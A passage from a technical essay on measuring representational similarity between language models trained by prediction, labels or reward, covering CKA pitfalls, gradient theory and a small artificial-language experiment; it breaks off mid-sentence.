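The CKA between a model trained on feedback and a model trained on prediction can come out at 0.99 or at 0.5 because of a few unusually large activations, the choice of test texts, or the use of too few texts. The score alone therefore doesn't prove whether the objective made a difference.

### One large coordinate

We can extend the four-sentence example by giving models A and B an identical third number, with values of 10, −10, −10 and 10 for the four sentences in order.

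| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, short | (1, 1, 10) | (1, 0, 10) |
| Grammatical, long | (1, −1, −10) | (1, 0, −10) |
| Ungrammatical, short | (−1, 1, −10) | (−1, 0, −10) |
| Ungrammatical, long | (−1, −1, 10) | (−1, 0, 10) |

The new column is uncorrelated with the other two, so each column contributes to CKA separately, in proportion to the square of its variance. Grammaticality and length have a variance of 1, and the new column has a variance of 100:

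$$\text{before: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\times 1}}=0.71,\qquad \text{after: }\frac{1+10{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}002\times 10{,}001}}=0.99995$$

The original difference is still there, because a linear readout can recover length from A but not from B. Most of the other measures also change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | above 0.999 |
| RSA | 0.50 | above 0.999 |
| PWCCA from A | 0.5 | 0.92 |
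| Angular Procrustes | 45° | 5.7° |
| Plain Procrustes | 2 | 2 |
| RankMe | 2 against 1 | 1.12 against 1.06 |

Plain Procrustes distance stays the same because, unlike the angular version, it isn't divided by the size of the hidden states.

A large number in only one model lowers the score. If B alone had the third column, CKA would fall to 0.007, although both models would still encode grammaticality identically.

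Real language models contain numbers like this, called massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They stay in the same columns whatever the input. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), they occur on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, and fade in the final layers.

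The largest activation values vary greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In models with very large values, one or two principal components can account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In the other models, it takes hundreds of components to account for that much.

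Two models can share these values and have little else in common. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, but the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. A few columns with very large values dominated the similarity. Masking them reduced a different measure, the cosine between the models' hidden states after a projection, from 0.88 to 0.29. When the researchers trained the small model to imitate the large one's hidden states, this cosine kept rising while accuracy fell by about 35 points from its peak.

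Masking the largest columns is a useful check, but those columns may matter to the model, so a researcher can report scores both with and without them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate channel for their answers, and the same kind of outlier formed again inside it. The paper interprets this as evidence that the outliers have a function. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations from outlier features, which are columns with large values on many tokens. In two Llama 2 models, the two kinds never occurred in the same column, so masking one kind would leave the other in place.

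### The choice of test texts

Without the third column, model B encodes only grammaticality. Between it and the earlier model that encodes only length, CKA is 0 and RSA is −0.5 across all four sentences. But if every grammatical test sentence is short and every ungrammatical one is long, the two models have identical distance tables, and both scores are 1.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect and demonstrate it in trained image classifiers. One network learned from ordinary photographs. Others learned from the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. These networks classified perfectly with the pixel and almost at chance without it, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects.

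The researchers chose one set of pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. When the test images included the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the pixel network for those positions was nearly as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower for other sets of positions, or when the test images had no pixel.

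Sentence length is one confound in language. If incorrect answers tend to be longer than correct ones, two models may appear to represent correctness similarly when one of them represents only length. Balancing the test set prevents this. The four sentences are balanced because they include every combination of length and correctness. Researchers can also use regression to remove the effect of a known confound, but Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely eliminates unknown ones.

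A test set is also only a sample of possible texts. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* treats the test inputs as random draws, so its conclusions can apply to inputs beyond those tested. This doesn't help if the whole pool they are drawn from has the same confound.

### One token or an average

Averaging over tokens can itself introduce a length confound. Suppose one column has a value of 8,000 for the first token of every text and values near zero for the other tokens. The column's average is about 800 in a ten-token text and 200 in a forty-token text. Centring doesn't remove this variation, so text length becomes a high-variance direction in every model with such an outlier, which raises CKA between those models.

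Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of this effect. Using only the last token also avoids it, but then all the texts should end the same way, because a final full stop can have its own outlier.

### Too few texts

CKA can be high between models that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated matrices of random numbers. If both have $N$ rows and $P$ columns, it simplifies to

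$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

At a width of 4,096, this gives a score of 0.80 for 1,000 texts, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. At a width of 768, the score for 1,000 texts is 0.43, so wider models look more alike on the same test set. Scores are less inflated for real hidden states because most of their variance lies in fewer directions.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of $K$ and $L$, which contain each text's dot product with itself and are positive whatever the models encode. A debiased version of CKA corrects for these entries and stayed near zero on random matrices in Murphy and colleagues' tests. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used a similar correction to make CKA independent of batch size.

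The correction isn't perfect. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that the usual debiased score can be far too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but less so for language models, where researchers can record every activation.

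Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one matrix so that the texts no longer match, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes the new zero point $\tau$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

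With $\tau=0.80$, a CKA of 0.85 is rescaled to $(0.85-0.80)/(1-0.80)=0.25$. If a researcher reports the best score among all pairs of layers, each shuffle must also take the best score among all pairs, because the maximum of 1,000 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Calibrating similarity scores can change the conclusion drawn from them. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, Gröger and colleagues measured the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but left it near 0.85 for a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours.

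Shuffling only tests whether a score is higher than chance, so it wouldn't detect a large shared column or a length confound. Both affect the score only when the texts are correctly matched, so their effect disappears in the shuffled data.

A researcher can increase the number of inputs until the score stops changing. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models was stable at 10,000 images, while CKA with a kernel that emphasises small distances needed 30,000.

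### Tests of the measures themselves

Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test favoured measures that stay reliable when the seed changes. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) added the requirement that a measure should respond when a representation loses useful information. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a 12-layer text model, starting with the smallest. They counted the deletion as detected once the measured change exceeded the difference between two training seeds. A linear classifier trained on the full hidden states identified the sentiment of film reviews with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

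| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed a large loss of information because the deleted directions had little variance. PWCCA detected this loss best but failed the seed test. Its scores put layer 7 of one model farther from layer 7 of a model trained with a different seed than from any other layer of the first model.

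Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances between representations went with larger differences in accuracy. Across their language tests, the three measures performed similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. In the hardest tests, where models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, none of the correlations exceeded 0.25.

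Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that one input can determine CKA almost entirely. Take a centred set of $N$ hidden states and a copy in which a single point $\hat x$ has moved very far away. As the distance grows, CKA between the two sets approaches

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat x\|^2}{\text{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{PR},\qquad PR=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

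The participation ratio $PR$, computed from the variances $\lambda_i$, is another estimate of the number of directions in use. With 10,000 texts, a participation ratio of 100 and a point of typical size, the similarity score approaches about 0.001 as that point is moved far away, even though the other 9,999 points are identical in both representations. If the next layer doesn't use the direction of the move, the model's output doesn't change.

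Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to change its CKA scores while imitating its original outputs. They could give its first and last layers a high CKA, or make all its layers dissimilar, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. CKA and behaviour can therefore vary almost independently, but ordinary training doesn't target CKA, so we can't infer from this experiment how often misleading scores arise naturally.

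*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures using six tests on language, vision and graph models. No measure was best everywhere. CKA, for example, ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

One of the ReSi tests is especially relevant to comparing objectives because it measures how well a score separates models that rely on different features. It uses planted shortcuts that reveal the correct label to varying degrees. On BERT sentiment classifiers, CKA scored 0.38 out of 1, and three measures based on nearest neighbours scored 0.64. So even the measure with the best overall rank for language can miss a difference in which features models rely on. All six tests used models trained for classification and mostly compared their last hidden layers, so the ranking may not hold for the middle layers of a text generator.

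*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* argues that standard similarity measures can't distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look alike. Telling these cases apart requires interventions on the model rather than a better choice of measure.

### Controls for a sound comparison

Comparing trained models with an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much similarity exists before any learning. Davari and colleagues compared an image network trained on correct labels, one that had memorised random labels, and one with random weights. The early layers of the three networks had fairly high CKA scores with one another, although their filters looked completely different. If two models trained on different objectives have a CKA of 0.90, and each scores 0.85 with an untrained model, most of the similarity may come from the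 architecture and the test texts. For models fine-tuned from the same base model, comparing each with the base model is equally important.

Researchers need to train models with several seeds per objective to separate the effect of the objective from that of the seed. With five models for each of two objectives, they can check whether the 25 pairs across objectives are reliably less similar than the 10 pairs within each objective.

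Pairs that share a model aren't independent, so a safer test shuffles the objective labels among the ten models. There are 126 ways to split them into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three models per objective, there are only 10 splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however large the difference is.

The models should also perform equally well, because a gap in ability can change the hidden states whatever the objective. One accuracy score may not be enough to show that they do. Ding and colleagues analysed 100 BERT models that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on sentences designed to expose a shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

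Matched data matter because even a small difference in training data can change the features a network learns. The pixel networks had the same architecture and classification task as the ordinary network, but a one-pixel difference in each training image was enough to make them learn different features.

Finally, the comparison needs more than one measure, because each has different weaknesses. CKA can miss changes in low-variance directions, while PWCCA can exaggerate differences between seeds. Linear CKA with and without the largest columns, Procrustes distance and a nearest-neighbour measure together would compensate for several of these weaknesses. The researcher should choose the measures before seeing the results, since with dozens available, a researcher who chooses afterwards could probably find one to support almost any conclusion. If CKA is high and the nearest-neighbour score is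 low, the models may share their largest directions but group individual texts differently.

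## What each objective asks of the hidden states in theory

A measured difference between two models means more if theory predicted it beforehand. Each training objective has its own gradient with respect to the last hidden state, and deriving that gradient shows which differences to look for.

### Next-token prediction factors a table

Imagine a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every context in the training text. Each entry is the log of the probability that the token follows the context. A language model fills in this table with two much smaller sets of numbers, the readout vectors $u_v$ and the hidden states $h_j$:

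$$\log p(v\mid x_j)=u_v\cdot h_j-c_j$$

The constant $c_j$ makes the probabilities in column $j$ add up to 1. The data contain neither the hidden states nor the readout vectors, so training has to find both together.

The gradient explains why contexts with similar continuations end up close to each other. Let $\hat p(v\mid x)$ be how often token $v$ follows context $x$ in the training text. A step of gradient descent moves the hidden state of $x$ in the direction

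$$\sum_v\big(\hat p(v\mid x)-p(v\mid x)\big)\,u_v$$

Training moves a hidden state towards the vectors of tokens that the model underpredicts and away from those it overpredicts. "The capital of France is" and "We spent our honeymoon in" have little in common, but "Paris" can follow both, so both hidden states move towards the vector for "Paris".

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) works out where this process ends. The analysis assumes that the network can put each hidden state anywhere, that hidden states have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. To approximate very long training, it adds a penalty on the size of the vectors and lets the penalty shrink to zero.

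Under these assumptions, the table of logits splits into two parts. One part stays finite and sets the relative probabilities of the tokens that follow a context. The other grows without limit, because giving zero probability to a token that never follows a context requires an infinitely low logit. The growing part depends only on which tokens follow a context, not how often.

Suppose "cat" follows one context 90% of the time and "dog" 10%, and a second context has these percentages reversed. "Ran" follows neither. For simplicity, let the hidden state be the three logits themselves, and let $R$ be the gap between the average logit of "cat" and "dog" and the logit of "ran". The two hidden states are then

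$$\big(\tfrac R3+1.10,\ \tfrac R3-1.10,\ -\tfrac{2R}3\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(\tfrac R3-1.10,\ \tfrac R3+1.10,\ -\tfrac{2R}3\big)$$

| Gap $R$ | Probability of "ran" | Cosine between the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.93 |

The model keeps "cat" nine times as likely as "dog" in one context and "dog" nine times as likely as "cat" in the other. Yet the hidden states for the two contexts become almost parallel as the model pushes the probability of "ran" toward zero. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues call this subspace collapse.

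They also give an approximation for contexts whose next tokens only partly overlap. If $n$ different tokens can follow each of two contexts, $o$ of those tokens are the same, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, it works out as

$$\cos(h_1,h_2)\approx\frac{o-n^2/V}{n-n^2/V}$$

If two contexts each have ten possible next tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, the cosine is about 0.5 when they share five of those tokens and about −0.01 when they share none.

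The researchers checked the theory on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. The pattern of cosines between the model's hidden states closely resembled the one they had calculated from the data alone.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) adds a prediction about the order of learning. The paper centres the table of which tokens can follow which contexts and uses singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength $\sigma_k$, its singular value. In a small dataset about organisms, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the second strongest separated mammals from other animals.

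For a squared-error loss and small starting weights, they show that a model learns pattern $k$ abruptly, at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, so it learns a pattern twice as strong in half the time. They don't prove this for cross-entropy, but a two-layer transformer did learn stronger patterns first. It could tell animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200.

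Most of these assumptions don't hold for large language models. The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it can't give every set of next tokens its own direction. Most long contexts also occur only once in a web-scale corpus. A model that reached the minimum loss on them would have memorised the corpus, and developers stop training long before that. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found clusters of related words in GPT-2's readout vectors, but other mechanisms could also produce such clusters.

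SFT keeps the pretraining loss, so in theory it can change the optimal arrangement of hidden states only by changing which tokens follow which contexts.

### Belief states

Predicting well also requires information that doesn't affect the next token. For example, suppose a source alternates letters and commas and stays in one of two hidden modes for the whole text, with both modes equally likely at the start. In mode 1, 80% of the letters are A and 20% are B, and in mode 2 the percentages are reversed.

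The probability of mode 1 is 0.8 after a single A and 0.2 after a single B. The next token is a comma in both cases, so the last hidden state can be the same. But the next letter is A with probability 0.68 after the A and 0.32 after the B, and predicting that letter one token later requires this difference.

A belief state is the set of probabilities of the hidden modes, given the text so far. Here there are two modes, so each belief state is a point on a line, given by the probability of one mode. That probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after one A and 0.94 after two. With three modes, the belief states would lie in a triangle. If a model tracks the belief states, its hidden states should contain a copy of this arrangement of points.

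In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden processes of this general kind and found that a linear map could recover the belief states from the hidden states. For some processes the last layer was enough, while for others the information was spread over several layers. This makes sense because computation at later positions in a transformer can use the lower layers' hidden states from earlier positions, but not the last layer's. The next-token loss also doesn't force a transformer to store the belief state at every position, since the transformer can recompute it from the earlier letters when needed.

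### Expansion and compression in a linear model

Li and colleagues studied the path that training takes to the limiting geometry, using a model simple enough to analyse. The model multiplies the input by one matrix to get the hidden state, then multiplies the hidden state by a second matrix to get the logits. It trains with cross-entropy, and the setup resembles language in that some tokens are much more common than others and the hidden state has too few dimensions to separate every token freely.

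Training first separates the common tokens. The hidden states then spread out as the model becomes more confident about those tokens, and effective rank rises. The rare tokens separate last. No directions are free for them, so the model reuses the strongest existing one, which concentrates variance there and lowers effective rank. Li and colleagues found a similar rise and fall across the checkpoints of real language models.

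Their explanation rests on how the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the hidden states grow:

$$\dot\sigma_i=\eta\,g_i\,\sigma_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction $i$. Strong directions grow faster in absolute terms, but effective rank falls only if they also grow by a larger factor. For example, if singular values of 2 and 1 grow to 6 and 2, effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.38. Compression therefore requires a larger $g_i$ for the strongest direction. In the simulation, the strongest direction pulled ahead after about 200 steps.

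The controls suggest that the compression requires both conditions, at least in this model. When all tokens were equally common, effective rank kept rising. It also kept rising with three-dimensional hidden states and four tokens. Three dimensions are enough for four tokens because adding the same constant to all four logits doesn't change the softmax output. Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to squared error, also removed the compression, even with skewed frequencies, although the model then learned only the most common tokens.

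The analysis assumes that learning from one example doesn't affect the output for any other. Li and colleagues call this unrealistic for language models, in which every example updates the same weights.

### Directions that the loss leaves free

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, argue that next-token prediction constrains hidden states only weakly. The second derivative of the loss shows why. It measures how sharply the loss curves when the hidden state moves, and it equals the covariance of the readout vectors under the model's own predictions:

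$$\nabla_h^2L=\sum_v p_v\,(u_v-\bar u)(u_v-\bar u)^\top,\qquad \bar u=\sum_v p_vu_v$$

If 20 tokens share nearly all the probability, the loss has noticeable curvature in at most 19 directions of the hidden state. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the loss is almost flat in the other 4,077 directions.

In the researchers' training runs, the effective rank of the last hidden states fell quickly under ordinary next-token prediction, while the average cosine between them rose. Their remedy, next implicit token prediction (NITP), adds a second loss that trains the last hidden state, after it passes through a small projection network, to predict the next token's hidden state in an early layer. When this prediction is accurate, the added loss has curvature in every direction that would rotate the hidden state. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.7 percentage points higher on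 MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with about 2% more training compute.

The argument about flat directions is correct for a single context but weaker for a whole model. A direction that doesn't matter after "The capital of France is" may matter a lot after "She opened the", and the same weights produce both hidden states. Flatness also can't explain why effective rank falls, because hidden states that are free to drift could just as well spread out. Li and colleagues observed periods of expansion as well as contraction in models trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

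The higher scores also don't establish that the geometry improves, because the added loss gives the model extra information about the next token, which could raise the scores by itself.

This freedom is compatible with the precise geometry that Zhao, Behnia and colleagues derived, because their size penalty selects one of the many arrangements that give the same predictions. Two training runs with the same loss but different weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, could therefore produce different hidden states and nearly identical outputs.

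### Labels and neural collapse

A right-or-wrong label constrains far fewer directions. With the classifier $q=\sigma(w\cdot h)$, a step of gradient descent moves the hidden state by a multiple of

$$(c-q)\,w$$

The label $c$ and the prediction $q$ affect only the size and sign of the step, so at any point in training, the loss pushes every example's last hidden state along the same line, $w$. With two output vectors, a classifier still has only one such line, the difference between the vectors, because only that difference affects the prediction. A reward model with a single score also has one line, and its loss pushes the preferred response's hidden state one way along $w$ and the rejected response's the other way.

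In the limit, each class shrinks to a single point. This is neural collapse, which Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, describes as hidden states converging to class means that have equal lengths, equal angles between them, and the same directions as the classifier's vectors. For $K$ classes, the cosine between any two class means is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

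With ten classes, the cosine between any two points is −0.11, and the points span nine dimensions. With two classes, the cosine is −1, so the points lie opposite each other on a line and the effective rank is 1. Next-token prediction has the same limiting arrangement if exactly one token follows each context, with thousands of classes instead of two.

Suppose a model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Neural collapse would remove sentence length, topic and tense from its last hidden state, while a next-token predictor needs all three to choose a continuation. The label loss doesn't reward the model for keeping this information there, but it doesn't actively erase it either. So a model that starts from pretrained weights may keep much of it unless weight decay or long training removes it.

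The label also constrains the lower layers less than the last one. To judge whether "The keys to the cabinet is missing" is grammatical, a model has to identify the subject, find its number and compare it with the verb's. The last layer can store the result in one direction, but the lower layers need more than one to compute it. Comparing only the last layer could therefore exaggerate how much a label changes a model's representations.

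### Reward with two possible answers

Consider a prompt with one right and one wrong answer. Let $z$ be the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so the probability of the right answer is $p=\sigma(z)$ and $dp/dz=p(1-p)$. Cross-entropy on the right answer pushes $z$ up by

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p=\frac1p\,p(1-p)=1-p$$

With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the expected reward is simply $p$, and the expected policy gradient is

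$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

The extra factor of $p$ appears because the model is rewarded only when it produces the right answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, its expected push is therefore $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | GRPO, large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
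| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

All three objectives have the same optimum, with $p$ approaching 1, but they move toward it at different speeds. If we follow the gradient in very small steps and adjust only $z$, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 5.6 units of training time with cross-entropy and 108 with the plain policy gradient.

All three also push the hidden state in the same direction, from the wrong answer's readout vector towards the right answer's. With a single prompt, the loss therefore affects only how fast the hidden state moves. The direction can differ when many prompts share the same weights. Suppose a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another 50% of the time. Cross-entropy pushes about twice as hard on the first problem, whereas the policy gradient pushes about 25 times as hard on the second. SFT should therefore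 build features for problems the model can't yet solve, while reward training should mostly strengthen features for problems it sometimes solves.

In an extreme example, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to find the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of a given symbol). In one setting, a quarter of the training texts showed the working and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write out correct working a quarter of the time and to guess otherwise. Their most likely response was a guess, so their accuracy was about 50% when they always gave that response.

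Reward training took them to 100% within a small number of updates. A simple calculation shows why. The worked answers are always right and the guesses are right half the time, so keeping only the correct responses doubles the odds of a worked answer. Its share grows from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73% in the following rounds. The models could already do the working, so this improvement needn't have involved new internal features. (The researchers measured accuracy and response length, not hidden states.)

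### How similar hidden states spread a reward

The hidden states that a model has before reward training also affect how that training changes its logits. When an update raises a token's logit after one context, it changes that token's readout vector. This changes the token's logit after every other context by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two contexts' hidden states.

Tomihari found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 between hidden states from different texts in Pythia-2.8B, and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When hidden states are this similar, rewarding a token in one context makes it noticeably more likely in many others. The model probably already favoured the rewarded token, because it had sampled it, so the reward makes the model more confident and its output less varied.

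SFT has the same side effect, but on tokens that someone else chose. In RL, low advantages lower the probability of sampled tokens, which counteracts the rise in confidence, so the net effect depends on the balance of rewards.

In Tomihari's reward-training run, the readout vectors approached their final values faster than any other group of weights. A study that compares only hidden states could miss this part of the change.

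### Correct answers in a preferred wording

With more than two possible outputs, SFT and reward training no longer have the same optimum. A correct answer can be worded in several ways. SFT on one person's answers also trains the model to use that person's wording, while a reward for correctness is the same for every correct wording.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, isolate this difference in a linear model. A fixed vector $x$ represents the prompt, each possible output $a$ has a weight vector $w_a$, and the outputs fall into two classes with the same meaning within each class. Let $a^\star$ be the teacher's answer, $R(a,x)$ the reward and $\bar R(x)$ the expected reward. The updates are

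$$\text{SFT:}\quad w_a\leftarrow w_a+\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[a=a^\star]-\pi(a\mid x)\big)\,x$$

$$\text{Reward:}\quad w_a\leftarrow w_a+\eta\,\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(R(a,x)-\bar R(x)\big)\,x$$

Suppose the outputs are "yes", "yeah", "no" and "nope", each with a probability of 0.25. The correct meaning is yes, and the teacher writes "yes". The multipliers of $\eta x$ are then:

| Output | SFT | Reward |
|---|---|---|
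| yes | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| yeah | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| no | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| nope | −0.25 | −0.125 |

SFT moves the two yes outputs up by an average of 0.25 and the two no outputs down by an average of 0.25, a difference of 0.5. The reward update produces half that difference, 0.25, because the correct class has probability one half. This is the same factor of $p$ as with two answers, and Liang and colleagues prove that it holds for any prompt and any weights in their model. SFT also lowers "yeah", a correct answer, as much as it lowers "no", while the reward update leaves "yes" and "yeah" equal.

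A preference for one wording can cause a wrong answer because the model outputs whichever single token scores highest. Suppose the correct answer is "no", both tokens meaning no score 1.0, and "yes" and "yeah" each score 0.5, so the model answers correctly. If training on another task then raises "yes" by 0.8 and lowers "yeah" by 0.8, their average is still 0.5, but "yes" now scores 1.3 and the model outputs it. The update is proportional to $x$, so this happens on old prompts that resemble the average prompt of the new task.

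Liang and colleagues simulated eight tasks in a row, with two classes of six outputs each. They approximated training on unlimited data by averaging over 10,000 new prompts at every step. Under these conditions, reward training forgot nothing, while SFT forgot some earlier tasks at every learning rate. With only 25 prompts per task, both methods made errors, but reward training made fewer at each learning rate.

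In a control where the teacher used all wordings equally, the difference in forgetting disappeared in the simulation with abundant data. It also disappeared when the average prompt was zero, because the prompts then had no shared direction that the wording preference could be linked to. So the teacher's choice of words caused the damage, and SFT on more varied correct answers would have avoided it.

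The damage can also be temporary. In a separate two-task simulation that started with perfect accuracy, SFT's error on the old task rose to 13.4%, then fell to 1.25% after much longer training, although the wording preference remained.

Some features of the setup favour reward training or limit how far the results apply to language models. The reward update includes an extra probability factor, so equal learning rates don't give equal step sizes, and some of reward training's advantage with few prompts may come from smaller steps. The main simulations also calculate the reward gradient exactly over all outputs, whereas real policy gradients use samples, which introduce random wording preferences.

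Finally, the proof that reward training does not change wording assumes that the model starts with no preferences, which is not true of any pretrained model. If "yes" starts with probability 0.4 and "yeah" with 0.1, their reward multipliers are 0.2 and 0.05. Reward training would then strengthen the wording the model already favored instead of the teacher's.

The prompt vectors in this model are fixed, so its results apply to the readout, not the hidden states. In a transformer, the same gradients would also reach the layers below, but the theory doesn't determine how much of the change would occur in the readout and how much in those layers.

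### Predictions to test in transformers

These theories lead to predictions that researchers can check with the similarity measures and with training runs that change one factor at a time.

| Prediction | Possible test | Assumption that real transformers break |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction groups contexts by their possible next tokens | Use RSA to compare distances between hidden states with overlap in next tokens, on texts balanced for topic | Hidden states can take any position, and training reaches the minimum loss |
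| Skewed token frequencies cause late compression | Train on two artificial languages that differ only in how skewed their token frequencies are | The network is linear, and examples don't affect each other |
| A two-way label reduces the last layer to one direction | Track effective rank in every layer of a classifier and a next-token predictor trained on the same sentences | Training continues until neural collapse |
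| Reward training changes hidden states most for problems that the model sometimes solves | Group problems by the base model's success rate and measure the change in each group | Prompts don't share weights |
| SFT causes less unrelated change when correct answers vary in wording | Fine-tune on one wording per answer or on many, with the same prompts and meanings | Prompt representations are fixed, and the model starts with no preferred wording |

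If reward training changes hidden states little on hard problems, the cause could be the factor of $p$ in the gradient or too few samples. When a problem has a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer and so give no reward signal. Running the same test with groups of 8 and 256 samples would help tell these explanations apart.

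## One small architecture trained on prediction, corrective feedback or reward

The artificial-language experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to directly testing whether the objective matters. Its models share a two-layer architecture and start from random weights, so none has representations left over from earlier next-token training. The researchers also scanned the brains of 102 adults learning the same language and tested which model's hidden states best matched the learners' brain activity.

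### The language and the models

The language, Brocanto2, has 13 words for describing moves in a board game. Nouns such as "pleck" and "vode" name the game tokens, and verbs such as "klin" name the moves. Articles and adjectives follow the noun and agree with it in gender, and full sentences use subject-object-verb order. The training material was 288 phrases and sentences. Half were grammatical, and each of the others contained one violation of gender agreement or word order.

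GPT-P learned to predict the next token in the 144 grammatical items. GPT-F learned to classify items as grammatical or ungrammatical from labels on 80% of the full set, and the researchers tested it on the other 20%. GPT-R learned the same classification from reward, using a policy gradient. Two more models each combined prediction with one of the other signals.

| Model | Training signal | Novel grammatical sentences | Correct judgements |
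|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-P | Next-token prediction | 91% | Not scored |
| GPT-F | Labels | Not scored | 100% |
| GPT-R | Reward | Not scored | 98% |
| GPT-PF | Prediction and labels | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-PR | Prediction and reward | 79% | 93% |

The generation score is the share of a model's sentences that were both grammatical and absent from its training data. The judgement test had only about 58 items (a fifth of 288), and the researchers kept whichever checkpoint did best in validation, so the 100% score may be slightly too high. When they trained GPT-R from ten random seeds, its peak accuracy averaged 96%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The human learners peaked at 79% on the seventh day.

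### Hidden states across objectives and seeds

To compare the models, Yang and colleagues ran all 288 items through each one and saved the hidden state of the final token. They built a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) of cosine distances for each layer and correlated the RDMs.

| Models compared | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-P and GPT-F | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| GPT-P and GPT-PF | 0.298 | 0.272 |
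| GPT-F and GPT-PF | 0.357 | 0.543 |
| Two seeds of GPT-P | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Two seeds of GPT-F | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Two seeds of GPT-R | 0.733 | 0.695 |

Seed noise limits how high a correlation between objectives could go. If GPT-P and GPT-F had the same underlying geometry and differed only through their seeds, the expected correlation between one run of each in layer 1 would be

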